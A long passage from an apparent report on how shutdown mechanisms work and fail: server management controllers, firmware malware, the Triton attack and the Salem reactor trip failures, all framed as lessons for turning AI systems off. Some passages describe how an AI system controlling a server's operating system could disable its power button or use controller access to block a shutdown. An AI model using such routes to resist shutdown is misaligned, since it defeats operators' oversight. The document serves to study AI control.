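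A few phones have switches for individual parts. The Librem 5, from the US company Purism, has one for the cellular modem, another for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and a third for the cameras and microphone. The modem switch lets a user turn off the cellular radio and still read documents or take notes, which is impossible with the battery removed. The Librem 5 runs a version of Linux instead of Android or iOS, so few people are likely to give up their usual phone for it.

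The switch's reliability also depends on how it connects to the radio. Huang and Snowden noticed that the iPhone 6's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module had a pin for disabling its radios, which Apple had left unconnected. A switch on that pin would be beyond the operating system's control but, unlike a switch in the module's power supply, would still depend on the module responding correctly.

The best argument against a mechanical battery switch is that it works for anyone holding the phone, so a thief could use it to stop Find My at once. Most owners are far more likely to have a phone stolen than to be spied on by a government, so it's understandable that Apple designed for them. A reporter or dissident may need the switch more than theft tracking, and could reasonably choose a different phone.

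The usual advice for someone who already owns an ordinary phone is to use a Faraday bag, which has a conductive lining that blocks radio signals. The bag works regardless of the phone's software, but small holes and gaps can let a good deal of signal through. The owner can test the bag by calling the phone, though Bluetooth may still get through even if the call doesn't. Leaving the phone somewhere else is safer, because it keeps running inside the bag and malware could record a conversation, then send it when the owner takes the phone out.

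### The European battery rule

A European Union law appears to be bringing back removable batteries. From 18 February 2027, Article 11 of the Batteries Regulation requires that people can remove and replace the portable batteries in products they buy. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines to facilitate the harmonised application of provisions on the removability* (2025) explain that an adult with no special experience must be able to do this with tools on general sale. The manufacturer must supply any specialised tool needed free with the product, and the job must not require heat or solvents.

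EU law lets phone manufacturers choose between a battery that an ordinary user can replace and a more durable one that only a professional needs to be able to replace. This choice comes from a regulation on the design of phones and tablets, which has applied since June 2025 and takes precedence over the separate Batteries Regulation. Annie Lab's *Overlapping EU regulations fueled confusion over smartphone batteries* (2026), a fact-check from Hong Kong, explains these rules to correct a widely shared post from April 2026, which claimed that the law would force Apple, Samsung and others to sell phones with batteries that travelers could swap on the go.

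To qualify for the second option, a smartphone's battery must keep at least 83% of its capacity after 500 full charges and 80% after 1,000. The phone must also be dust-tight and survive temporary immersion in water. Annie Lab checked the EU's product database and concluded that most flagship phones from Apple and Samsung probably qualify. The iPhone 15 and later models meet the 1,000-charge standard, according to TechRadar's *The EU requires phone makers to fit 'readily removable' batteries from next year*. The campaign group Right to Repair Europe called the outcome a missed opportunity.

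On 14 July 2026 the European Commission adopted further exemptions, to take effect unless the European Parliament or national governments objected within two months, according to MLex's *Smartwatches, other products exempted from EU user battery replacement rules* (2026). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2026* (2026) exempts many wearable devices, such as smartwatches and smart glasses, if opening them could make them less safe, durable or watertight. It also exempts food thermometers, equipment for explosive atmospheres, drug-delivery devices worn on the body and some electronics on farm and building machinery. Electric toys are exempt until the end of July 2030. An independent professional must still be able to replace the battery in all of these products.

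The start date may also change. Peters (2026), writing in *EU Battery Rules* for the technology lobby group CCIA, reported that the European Parliament's environment committee backed a one-year delay on 1 December 2026. The delay is not yet law, and the EU would have to adopt it before 18 February. CCIA wants a delay of at least 18 months for wearables and other compact devices. Either delay should make little difference to smartphones, which already have their own rules.

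The Commission says that Article 11 is meant to keep products from becoming useless too early and to get more old batteries collected. It does not mention giving people a way to cut the power. The law exempts some devices, such as pacemakers and certain ten-year smoke alarms, from needing a battery that the user can remove, because losing power could endanger someone. Even a phone that meets the stricter option may need a screwdriver and tweezers to open, which is fine for replacing a worn-out battery but too slow for cutting the power in a hurry.

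## The management controller that powers servers on and off

Most servers are in locked rooms, often far from the people who run them. An administrator usually turns one off by sending a message to its *management controller*, a small separate computer on the server's main board. The industry calls it a baseboard management controller, or BMC. HPE sells its version as iLO, Dell as iDRAC and Oracle as ILOM.

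### A computer that starts first and stops last

A management controller has its own firmware, operating system and network address, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). It also has its own processor, memory, storage and list of user accounts, according to Moore's Black Hat security conference talk, *Lights Out* (2026). Some controllers have their own network port, and others share the server's.

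The controller runs on standby power. It starts when someone connects the server to the mains, before any of the server's own software runs, and it keeps running after the server shuts down. According to Moore's slides, "Only removing AC power stops it."

With one login to the management controller, an administrator gets much the same remote control that Intel's AMT gives over some office computers, and can also update the server's firmware. Data center operators normally work this way. Among thousands of servers, some regularly hang, and a hung operating system can't respond to an ordinary remote login. The controller can still restart the machine because it works even when the operating system is unavailable (InfoQ, 2026).

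### Sending a power command

Administrators control servers through two main standards, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and Redfish. Intel, HP, NEC and Dell published the first version of IPMI in 1998. Redfish is newer, and its commands are web requests. DMTF, the industry body that maintains Redfish, designed it for servers and later extended it to most data-center equipment.

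To change a server's power state through Redfish, a program sends the controller a request with a "reset type". The open-source firmware project OpenBMC lists nine of these, including:

- **GracefulShutdown** is a shutdown request to the operating system.
- **ForceOff** turns the server off without the operating system's cooperation.
- **PowerCycle** turns the server off and on again.
- **On** starts it.
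- **PushPowerButton** imitates someone pressing the button on the front.

A graceful shutdown, like a short press of a desktop computer's power button, depends on the operating system to carry it out. Lenovo's *POST*, a manual page on these commands, explains that the command triggers whatever power-button action the operating system is set to perform. If the server doesn't shut down, Lenovo advises the administrator to check that setting or contact the operating system's supplier.

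The forced off avoids this problem. The equivalent command in Intel's IPMI specification (2015) puts the server into soft off without a clean shutdown and is meant for emergencies. An optional, gentler IPMI command has the controller imitate a fatal overheating signal so that the operating system shuts itself down.

A reply to any of these commands may only mean that the controller has accepted the command. In Lenovo's example for one server, the controller returns a task marked "New", and Lenovo tells the administrator to wait five seconds and then check the reported power state. IPMI also lets a controller reply before it acts. However, its status message includes a bit that records when the controller tried to turn the server on or off and the server did not reach the right state.

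The same message uses a single value for "off", whether the server is hibernating, in soft off or in mechanical off. An administrator can usually tell which, because the controller needs power to reply, so the server is almost certainly still on standby.

The controller also stores whether the server should stay off, start or return to its last state when mains power comes back. Someone who shuts off a server at a circuit breaker can't tell by looking at the server which setting a remote administrator has chosen.

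### Disabling the front button

IPMI has an optional command, Set Front Panel Enables, which can disable the power, reset, sleep and diagnostic buttons separately. It disables the power button "for power off only", so the button may still turn the server on. The specification makes no exception for a long press, so the four-second hold that forces most desktop computers off may do nothing on a server.

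Controllers for AI hardware have this command too. The chip maker Graphcore lists it in its *Summary of supported IPMI commands*, and openUBMC, a newer firmware project, documents it in *Set Front Panel Button Enables* (2025). Redfish's standard server actions, defined in DMTF's *ComputerSystem.v1_28_0* (2026), include a reset but no command to disable the button. Manufacturers provide their own settings instead. Dell, for example, has a firmware setting that enables or disables the front power button, and administrators can usually change such settings over the network.

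Oracle disables the external power button by default on its cloud servers. *Setting the External Power Button Override Policy on x86 Servers* says this is to prevent accidental shutdowns. While the button is disabled, staff have to use the controller's web page or command line instead. On Oracle's servers for ordinary businesses, the button works by default. The controller logs any change to the setting on both kinds of server.

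Lenovo's *Power* describes a broader setting. Disabling the "ACPI Fixed Power Button" stops the front button from triggering the operating system's shutdown and also disables the controller's options for orderly shutdown. The page does not mention forced power-off, which presumably still works.

Preventing accidents is a good reason to disable the power button. A technician reaching into a crowded rack could easily bump it and stop a machine that hundreds of customers are using. But a disabled button generally looks like a working one, so a technician who needs it in an emergency may lose time pressing it before trying something else.

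*Updated privilege for set front panel command* (Puli, 2019) changed OpenBMC so that only administrators could use the command that disables the front button. However, Moore reports that OpenBMC treats any command arriving over the internal link from the server's own operating system as an administrator's, without requiring a password. An AI system with full control of the operating system could therefore disable the front button of the server it runs on. OpenBMC includes a filter that can block such commands, but the operator has to turn it on.

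### When an intruder controls the controller

In December 2021 the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that hid in the firmware of HP's iLO controllers. Attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organizations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. SecurityWeek reported that the malware first appeared in 2020 and seemed to rely on flaws other researchers had already disclosed.

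The iLOBleed malware survived server restarts and operating system reinstalls because the controller has its own storage, and it kept running when administrators turned an infected server off. Amnpardaz's researchers thought the controller attracted attackers partly for "being always running and never shutting down" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

iLOBleed also blocked firmware updates and reported that they had succeeded, according to the security firm Eclypsium. Nobody seems to have caught it faking a server's power state, but malware that can fake an update could probably report "off" for a server that was on. An administrator who suspects this needs evidence from outside the controller, such as a power meter or a colleague standing next to the machine.

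The second case affected more manufacturers. AMI makes MegaRAC, controller software that many server makers build into their products. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let a remote attacker get past MegaRAC's login. SecurityWeek reported that products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo had the flaw, and that an attacker could use it to take control of a server, change its firmware or damage the motherboard.

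AMI released a fix the same month, but attackers found machines without it. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited and gave federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first management-controller flaw on the list. Anyone who could reach an affected machine's controller over the network could potentially turn the server on or off. They could also damage the motherboard, which would shut the server down and leave the owner unable to restore it remotely.

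### Exposed controllers in 2026

Operators are supposed to keep controllers off the public internet, but many do not. In July 2026, researchers at Lava found 36,872 exposed controllers, some of them in AI data centers (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). The controllers had a flaw that researchers described 13 years ago (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). The IPMI login process gives a stranger a scrambled form of the password, which they can try to crack. Moore points out that the IPMI standard requires this, so manufacturers can't remove it without violating the standard.

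Moore, who co-founded the security company runZero, published a larger count in August. A scan of the public internet found 83,659 controllers, excluding almost 28,000 devices that looked like decoys. Of all the machines that responded to IPMI, 7,614 accepted a login with an empty username. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some controllers had a web login that needed no password and managed servers containing a million dollars' worth of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems.

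The same project found 123 flaws in products from eight vendors. Moore relied heavily on language models, which processed 38 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in one month. Current AI systems can therefore help find weaknesses in the equipment that operators would use to turn those systems off, at least under an expert's direction.

Companies that run or supply AI hardware have also found flaws. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of June 2026 describes one, found by a team at the AI cloud company CoreWeave, that could let an attacker with administrator rights permanently compromise a controller. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working attacks, and warns that one compromised controller can give an intruder access to a whole fleet.

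Most of these findings concern weaknesses rather than attacks, and a careful operator's controllers would not show up in an internet scan. But Kerner reports that runZero found more exposure inside its customers' networks than on the internet, because nobody had expected outsiders to scan those networks.

### Power strips, racks and fleet software

A server's controller is only one of the devices that can turn the server off. In many racks, the servers plug into a networked power strip whose outlets an administrator can switch remotely. A power-off command to the controller leaves the controller itself running, but switching off all the outlets that feed the server stops both. Fleet software sits above these devices and sends power commands to many machines at once.

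SambaNova makes AI chips and sells them in complete racks. Its manual, *Power Management*, recommends using its fleet software for routine shutdowns. If the software is unavailable, staff follow this order:

1. Shut down the host module, which coordinates the rack's AI chips, through its operating system or its management controller.
2. Wait until the host is fully off, then turn off the modules that hold the AI chips through their own controllers.
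3. Turn off the network equipment, starting with the data switch and ending with the access switch, which carries the management network.

The manual lists the front buttons as a way to turn the modules on, but does not mention them in the power-off steps. Those steps also do not include opening the circuit breakers on the power strips, so the controllers should still have standby power after staff complete them.

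The access switch has to be turned off last because the other steps depend on the network connection it provides. After it is off, nobody can switch the power strips' outlets remotely, and SambaNova tells staff to restore power by toggling the breakers by hand. This makes it harder for both administrators and intruders to restart the rack remotely.

NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Power shelves convert the mains supply to direct current and feed it to a busbar, a thick metal conductor that runs down the back of the rack. The trays connect to the busbar when they slide into the rack. Turning off a tray through its management controller leaves the busbar live. Trays have no mains cord, so a person who wants to cut the power has to slide out every tray or disconnect the shelves. Shelves like these usually have controllers too, so software can also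 switch them.

If a server is giving off smoke or flames, Fujitsu's *Emergency Power Off* tells staff to remove all the power cords from the back of the chassis. Servers usually have more than one power supply, and any one that is still connected may keep the machine running.

SambaNova warns staff not to turn off equipment during a firmware update, presumably because an interrupted update can leave the equipment unable to start. Staff can ignore the warning in a fire, but an operator who only suspects that something is wrong might hesitate to cut the power.

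### If the management network fails

The management network can stop working, or an intruder can take it over. The two problems leave staff with different controls:

| Control | If the network is down | If an intruder controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet software | Cannot reach the servers | Intruder may be able to use it |
| Management controller | No remote commands | Intruder may turn servers on or off |
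| Front power button | Works unless disabled | Intruder may have disabled it |
| Outlets on a networked strip | No remote switching | Intruder may switch them back on |
| Manual breakers and power cords | Work | Work |

Remote shutdown resembles energize-to-trip wiring in that a command has to arrive before the equipment turns off, so the servers keep running if the network fails.

IPMI does have a watchdog timer, which is closer to a fail-safe trip. Software has to keep resetting the timer, and if it reaches zero, the controller can turn the server off or restart it. But a program on the server normally resets it, so the timer detects a hung operating system. To make servers stop when people lose contact with them, an operator would have to arrange for the resets to come from outside the server, and a faulty network cable could then stop a whole data center.

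### Why operators prefer remote control

Operators can fairly argue that sending a person is usually slower and less reliable than shutting servers down remotely. If it takes 30 seconds to find a server and pull its cords, one person would need almost 42 hours to stop 5,000 of them. Using breakers is faster because each one can stop many machines, but someone still has to get to the building. Fleet software can send a shutdown command to every server within minutes, and a graceful shutdown gives each one time to save its work.

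According to Vertiv's *When BMC fails*, organizations with the right remote equipment can resolve up to 60% of incidents in under 15 minutes, while sending a technician leaves a cluster idle for one to four hours on average. Vertiv sells this equipment, and its figures are for repairs rather than shutdowns, but sending a technician adds travel time to both.

Remote control also has a safety advantage. If an AI system has taken over a server's operating system but cannot interfere with the controller, the controller is a better off switch than anything in the operating system, because an administrator can use it to force the server off without the AI system's cooperation.

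It is less certain how often that condition holds. The operating system can reach the controller through OpenBMC's internal link, and Moore describes other routes in widely used controller chips and in HPE's iLO. Vertiv warns that a controller can fail at the same time as its server because they share hardware, a power supply and often a network.

Vertiv's solution is a serial console server, a separate device with a direct cable to each machine. It gives an administrator a text connection when the usual network is down, but software still has to carry out the commands the administrator types. Moore's scan also found 6,345 of these devices on the public internet.

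### Partial remedies

One remedy is to publish the controller's firmware, as OpenBMC does, so that anyone can check it for faults or hidden functions. This helps only if someone does check it. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero blog post from September 2026, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, including one that let attackers bypass its login. Another of the flaws let people without an account knock out the controller's web service, according to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254*. An attacker who did this just before an emergency could delay a shutdown without gaining control of a server.

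Manufacturers can also sign their firmware, so that a controller accepts an update only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature. This should stop malware like iLOBleed from installing itself, if the check works. But in 2018 researchers found ways around HPE's signature check and secure startup, according to a Black Hat (2021) presentation. In 2026 IBM fixed a fault in the checking code that let a malicious signed file make the controller unavailable, according to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-22796*. Signing also doesn't prevent anyone who has the password from giving commands to genuine firmware.

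Operators also have to install the fixes. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly partly blame infrequent firmware updates for leaving servers open to attack. Updating a controller can interrupt an operator's access to the server, so updates are easy to put off.

A separate management network probably helps most, because an intruder then has to get onto it before attacking any controller. It works best if each controller has its own cable and switch port. On many servers, however, the controller shares a port with the server, and Kerner reports that a controller that loses its settings may join whatever network that port is plugged into. Moore notes that an IPMI command can switch even a controller with its own port to a shared one.

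Separate cables do not protect against authorized users of the network. If an operator has an AI system manage its servers, that system needs access to the controllers and can then send the same power commands as a human administrator. The operator can limit the system's account to reading temperatures and error logs, but then the system could not restart a hung server, which is one of the most useful things it could do.

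## Emergency shutdown in refineries and nuclear reactors

Software also controls emergency shutdowns in factories, refineries and nuclear power plants, where a failure can kill people. Engineers guard against this in two main ways. Makers of factory and refinery equipment have an independent body certify the software by checking its design and testing. A cyberattack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 tested this approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also wants reactor operators to have manual controls that work even if all the safety computers fail together. The best evidence for manual controls comes from a New Jersey reactor in 1983, though the part that failed there was mechanical.

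### Emergency stops on machines

The emergency stop on a factory machine is usually a red button on a yellow background. One human action must be enough to trigger it, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. The standards treat it as an addition to guards and interlocks, because a stop button doesn't keep people away from moving parts. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the button to latch mechanically and a person to reset it by hand, Machine Design's *Designing E-Stop Switches* reports. A computer's power button springs back after a press, so the button itself doesn't keep the machine off.

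Two other standards, IEC 60204-1 internationally and NFPA 79 in the United States, divide stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** immediately cuts power to the motors and other parts that move the machine, which then coasts to a halt.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be Category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or Category 1, which stops the machine under power and then cuts it. A heavy grinding wheel can coast for minutes after losing power, so braking it first may be safer. Category 1 requires more equipment to work, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power even if the braking fails.

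Unplugging a desktop computer is like a Category 0 stop. Shutting it down normally and then unplugging it is like a Category 1 stop. Pressing the power button is closest to Category 2 because standby power stays on, so it would not qualify as an emergency stop on a factory machine.

Even a Category 0 stop may leave parts of a machine live, since it only has to cut power to the parts that cause movement. The electrical manufacturer Eaton therefore distinguishes an emergency stop from "emergency switching off", which disconnects the electricity supply to protect people from shock.

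### From wires to certified software

Emergency stops in US factories used to rely on wires and relays. A 2002 revision of NFPA 79 allowed programmable safety controllers and let manufacturers connect emergency stops to a *safety bus*, a network that carries safety signals. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* reports that the revision also permitted Category 1 emergency stops; previously, only Category 0 was allowed. The article suggests that factories could become safer at lower cost. Its main source worked for Siemens, which sells this equipment, but a network does need much less wiring than a separate circuit for every button.

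A safety bus can be fail-safe in much the same way as a wire. The sender transmits messages at short, regular intervals, and the receiver shuts down the machine if they stop arriving. Safety controllers also check their own circuits. In one design from Rockwell Automation's *Safety Functions Documents*, a controller monitors a guard door and cuts power to the machine if the door opens or the monitoring circuit develops a fault.

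The main standard for certifying such equipment is IEC 61508. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with higher levels requiring a lower probability that the equipment will fail when needed. For hardware, a manufacturer can estimate that probability from how often relays and chips break down. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and nobody knows how many mistakes remain. So for software, the standard mostly regulates how programmers specify, write, review and test the code, with stricter methods at higher levels.

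In its answer to Wrigley, OSHA presumed that a programmable controller was inadequate for isolating machines. That is compatible with certifying such controllers for emergency stops, which have to halt a machine quickly. Isolation has to keep the machine off for hours, perhaps with a worker's arms inside it, so software that is good enough for an emergency stop may not be good enough for isolation.

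### The Triton attack

Refineries and chemical plants have a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure rises too far. It is separate from the control system that runs the plant from day to day. One widely used safety controller is the Tricon, from Schneider Electric's Triconex brand. Its three main processors run the same program and vote on the result, so that one faulty processor can't prevent or cause a shutdown.

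In 2017 attackers put malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan on Tricon controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes it as the first known malware designed to attack safety systems. The US government blames a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*.

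The malware changed the controller's firmware in memory, which let the attackers run their own code on the controller at any time. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) warns that an attacker with this ability could interfere with a plant's ability to fail safely. The attackers could have disabled the plant's protection while leaving it running normally, and the operators might not have known until the pressure rose and the protection system did not respond.

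The plant shut down safely. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reported that the controllers' redundant processors had compared their application code and the code had failed a validation check. The controllers treated this as a fault and went to their safe state, which stopped the process. Mandiant thought the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by accident.

The Tricon's shutdown counts partly in favor of certified equipment. Its designers had assumed that a processor might fail, so they made the controller stop the plant if it could not confirm that it was working correctly. This worked even though the cause was an attack they may never have considered. But the check detected the attack because the attackers made a mistake, and more careful attackers might have avoided it.

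### A key that firmware reads

The Tricon has a physical key switch. Engineers can load a new program when the key is at PROGRAM, but the controller is supposed to block changes when it is at RUN. Triton could be installed only while the key was at PROGRAM, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, so someone at the plant had presumably left it there.

Turning the key back would not have helped once the malware was in place. The attackers could then read and change the controller's memory and run code with the key in any position, including RUN, according to a CISA report quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018). The key relied on firmware to block changes rather than blocking them physically, so it was no longer reliable once attackers had altered the firmware.

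Firmware handled the key, although most people would assume a metal key is a hardware control, as they would a server's front power button. A key that physically disconnected the programming cable would have worked regardless of the firmware, but operators might have lost any monitoring data that used the same cable. That may be one reason to let firmware handle the key.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and store it securely, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch was in the program position. Removing the key should make an attack much harder, because Triton needed the switch in that position to get into the controller. The alarm is weaker protection if it relies on the controller to report the switch's position accurately.

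Certification under IEC 61508 mainly addresses faults and honest mistakes. The current edition asks designers to consider malicious action but leaves most of the detail to separate security standards. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack*, by the certification company exida, points out that risk assessments for process plants usually assume each layer of protection works independently, but an intruder who gets in at one point may be able to disable several at once. In March 2022 the FBI warned that attackers would probably keep targeting safety systems, whichever company made them.

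A spring-loaded relief valve still opens at high pressure after such an attack, because it contains no software. Whether a person can still shut the plant down depends on how the emergency shutdown button is wired. If the button is an input to the safety controller, attackers who have taken over the controller can block its signal. If the button directly cuts the current that holds the shutdown valves in their running position, it works without the controller.

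### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

The Salem Unit 1 reactor in New Jersey had a manual control that worked when the automatic one failed. Like other reactors of its type, it used electricity to hold its control rods above the core. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series, and if either opened, the rods fell into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip or *scram*.

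Each breaker had two devices that could open it: a fail-safe undervoltage attachment and a shunt trip, which needs voltage to operate. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that the automatic protection system sent its signal only to the undervoltage attachment. The manual control sent a signal to both.

On 25 February 1983 the reactor was starting up, at about 12% power, when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but the undervoltage attachments on both breakers stuck, so neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later (NRC documents give figures between 24 and 30). The shunt trips then opened the breakers, and the control rods fell.

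A fail-safe circuit can still contain a mechanical part that jams. At Salem, the fail-safe undervoltage attachment failed because friction in its linkage kept it from lifting a bar inside the breaker, but the device that needs power worked.

Investigators then discovered that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier, on 22 February. Nobody had noticed because the operators had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The plant restarted the next day and ran until the second failure with a protection system that, the NRC (1983) told Senator Joseph Biden, "could not be considered operable".

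The plant had a printout showing the order and timing of events. NRC commissioner John Ahearne wanted the letter to include the facts that no procedure required anyone to interpret the timing and that staff lacked training in using the printout. The operators could see that the reactor was off, but they couldn't easily see which device had turned it off. They needed to know that to judge whether the automatic system would work next time.

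### Why both breakers failed

The two breakers at Salem were in series, which should have protected against the failure of one, but they were the same model, contained the same attachment and had received the same poor maintenance. The NRC calls it a *common-cause failure* when several systems, usually identical, fail for a shared reason. A third identical breaker might not have helped.

The staff at Salem had plenty of warning. An undervoltage attachment had jammed at the H. B. Robinson plant in December 1973, and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, advised plants in early 1974 to clean and lubricate the part. In its first bulletin, Westinghouse recommended a lubricant that tended to collect dirt, and it corrected this in a second. Single breakers later failed at several other plants, and at Salem. Yet the work orders for maintenance at Salem in January 1983 described the job as unrelated to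 safety equipment, so it received no quality assurance review, according to the NRC. Ahearne noted that the Westinghouse representative who advised on that work did not know about the bulletins either.

NRC staff had assumed that a reactor would fail to scram about three times in 100,000 attempts, but Salem's automatic system failed twice in four days. The reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly, so the public was in no serious danger. But the NRC told Biden that at full power the pressure could have risen considerably if the operators had not acted promptly. It proposed fining the plant's owner $850,000.

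### Changes after Salem

An NRC task force reported in NUREG-1000 on what other plants should learn from Salem. Based on its findings, the NRC sent reactor owners *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* in July 1983. It required every pressurized water reactor that used trip breakers to let the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well. An automatic trip would then reach two different devices, either of which could open the breaker.

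Plants also had to test the two devices separately, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*, which summarizes the changes. The manual trip operated both devices at once, so a test that used it would appear to succeed as long as one of them worked, and a jammed undervoltage attachment could go unnoticed for months. The NRC also required plants to find out why an unplanned shutdown had happened, and whether the safety equipment had worked properly, before they restarted.

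The separate tests proved useful in July 1991, when a monthly test revealed another failed undervoltage attachment at Salem Unit 1, as the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-09* describes. In 1984 the NRC also adopted a wider rule on failures to scram. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule came too late, because other measures had already reduced the danger.

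### Manual controls that differ from the computers

*Diversity* means using equipment that works in different ways, so that one flaw is unlikely to disable all of it. It became more important as nuclear plants replaced relays with computers. Four identical safety computers can protect a reactor if one breaks down, but all four run the same program, so they contain the same mistakes. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for staff who review digital systems, says that testing can't remove this problem because, except for a few fairly simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail.

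In 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a policy in SECY-93-087, and the commissioners approved most of it. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* required a company that wanted digital protection to look for common-cause failures. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed another way to perform that function, or a different function that would protect the reactor. The main control room also needed displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these had to be independent of the safety computers and different from them.

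The staff had wanted these manual controls to be hardwired, but the commissioners treated that only as general guidance, to apply where practical. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) confirms that the controls still don't need to be hardwired. A plant may therefore use a second computer for them, if the same flaw is unlikely to affect both computers.

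Where the control connects also matters, and the 2024 guidance gives the example of connecting a manual control downstream of any equipment that the shared failure could affect. A laptop's power button is often upstream of the embedded controller's firmware, while a switch in a desktop computer's PS_ON# wire is downstream of the motherboard's firmware.

The 1993 policy addresses hidden design mistakes. A second computer with different software should protect well against them, but an intruder who can reach both computers over a network could attack each in turn. The guidance mentions a one-way hardware link as an acceptable way to send data out of a safety system without letting outsiders in. A wired button is probably the simpler choice for protection against an intruder.

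### What the 2023 revision relaxed

In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to make the policy more flexible. Dorman (2022) explained in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* that the old version required a backup whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, even if the added risk was small. The commissioners approved the revision in May 2023. It lets a company omit a different backup system if it shows that other measures prevent or limit the failure, or that the failure adds little risk.

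One way to show that the risk is small is to assume the software is certain to fail and calculate how much more likely damage to the reactor core becomes. The 2024 guidance treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as insignificant, with a stricter limit for large early releases of radiation. Dorman said the staff would not accept an argument that good design had made a highly important system unlikely to fail, because there was too little experience to estimate the probability reliably. Certification under IEC 61508 relies much more on trust that good development methods make such failures rare.

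The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, wanted to apply the same risk calculations to the manual controls. The staff refused because, without separate controls and displays, operators could not take over if a common-cause failure disabled the computers. The staff were willing to consider exceptions case by case.

The commissioners went further than their staff by adding a sentence that lets a company propose a different approach if the plant's design is as safe (NRC, *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development*, 2023). They also let companies use risk analysis to decide which functions are important enough to need manual controls. These changes may make sense for new kinds of reactor that cool themselves without pumps or have no conventional control room. But the NRC no longer requires separate manual controls in every case, so the public will have to rely on its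 reviewers to judge the alternatives well.

### The price of each approach

Certified software is cheaper to install and easier to change than wired circuits. It can detect many of its own faults and react faster than a person. But if the assessors missed a flaw, or an intruder changes the software after they approved it, the plant may have no other protection.

Separate manual controls cost more because a plant has to buy, test and maintain a second set of equipment and train people to use it. Every extra way to trip a reactor can also trip it by mistake. According to a comment in the NRC's files that argues against requiring diversity automatically, two different devices are almost never equally reliable, so owners may buy an inferior backup with money that would have been better spent on the main system. This objection is reasonable when the most likely failures are random, but weaker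 when a single flaw could disable every copy of the better device, as happened at Salem.

A manual control also can't shut down a reactor if the equipment it triggers doesn't work properly. In June 1980 operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama pressed the manual scram buttons, but many of the control rods on one side of the core did not go in fully. Water pressure drives the rods at that plant, and the pipework meant to receive the water they displace was already partly full. The operators needed several attempts to insert all the rods.

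Operators also have to act in time. The NRC's reviewers accept a manual action as a backup only if the company shows that operators can perform it reliably before the situation becomes dangerous. Salem's operators acted in about 25 seconds, but they were in a staffed control room with the right button in front of them.

Refineries use both mechanical relief valves and certified controllers. According to the NRC's *Digital I&C for New Builds or Plant Upgrades*, the nuclear industry has guidance on using IEC 61508 certificates to help decide whether commercial digital equipment is good enough for safety work.

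### After the reactor stops

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. An emergency shutdown, or trip, ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full-power heat output, or around 200 megawatts in a large reactor. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

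Dorman lists five critical safety functions that operators must be able to control by hand. Only one, control of the nuclear reaction, amounts to turning the reactor off. The other four keep the core cool and covered with water and keep radioactive material inside the building. Nuclear engineers therefore need an off switch that stops one process and leaves much other equipment running, often with its own emergency power.

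Computer chips stop producing heat almost as soon as they lose power. Cutting the power to a data center may destroy unsaved work, damage some equipment and interrupt services that people depend on, but the computers don't need electricity afterwards to stay safe. Designers can therefore have an emergency shutdown cut power to the cooling as well as the chips, which would be a disaster at a reactor.

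## Cutting the power to a whole data center

Cutting all the power to a data center at once is hard because engineers design these sites to keep running when part of the supply fails. A large site can draw on the public grid, generators and batteries, and when one stops, another takes over automatically. Anyone who wants the computers off has to stop every source, including the backups.

### From the grid to the chip

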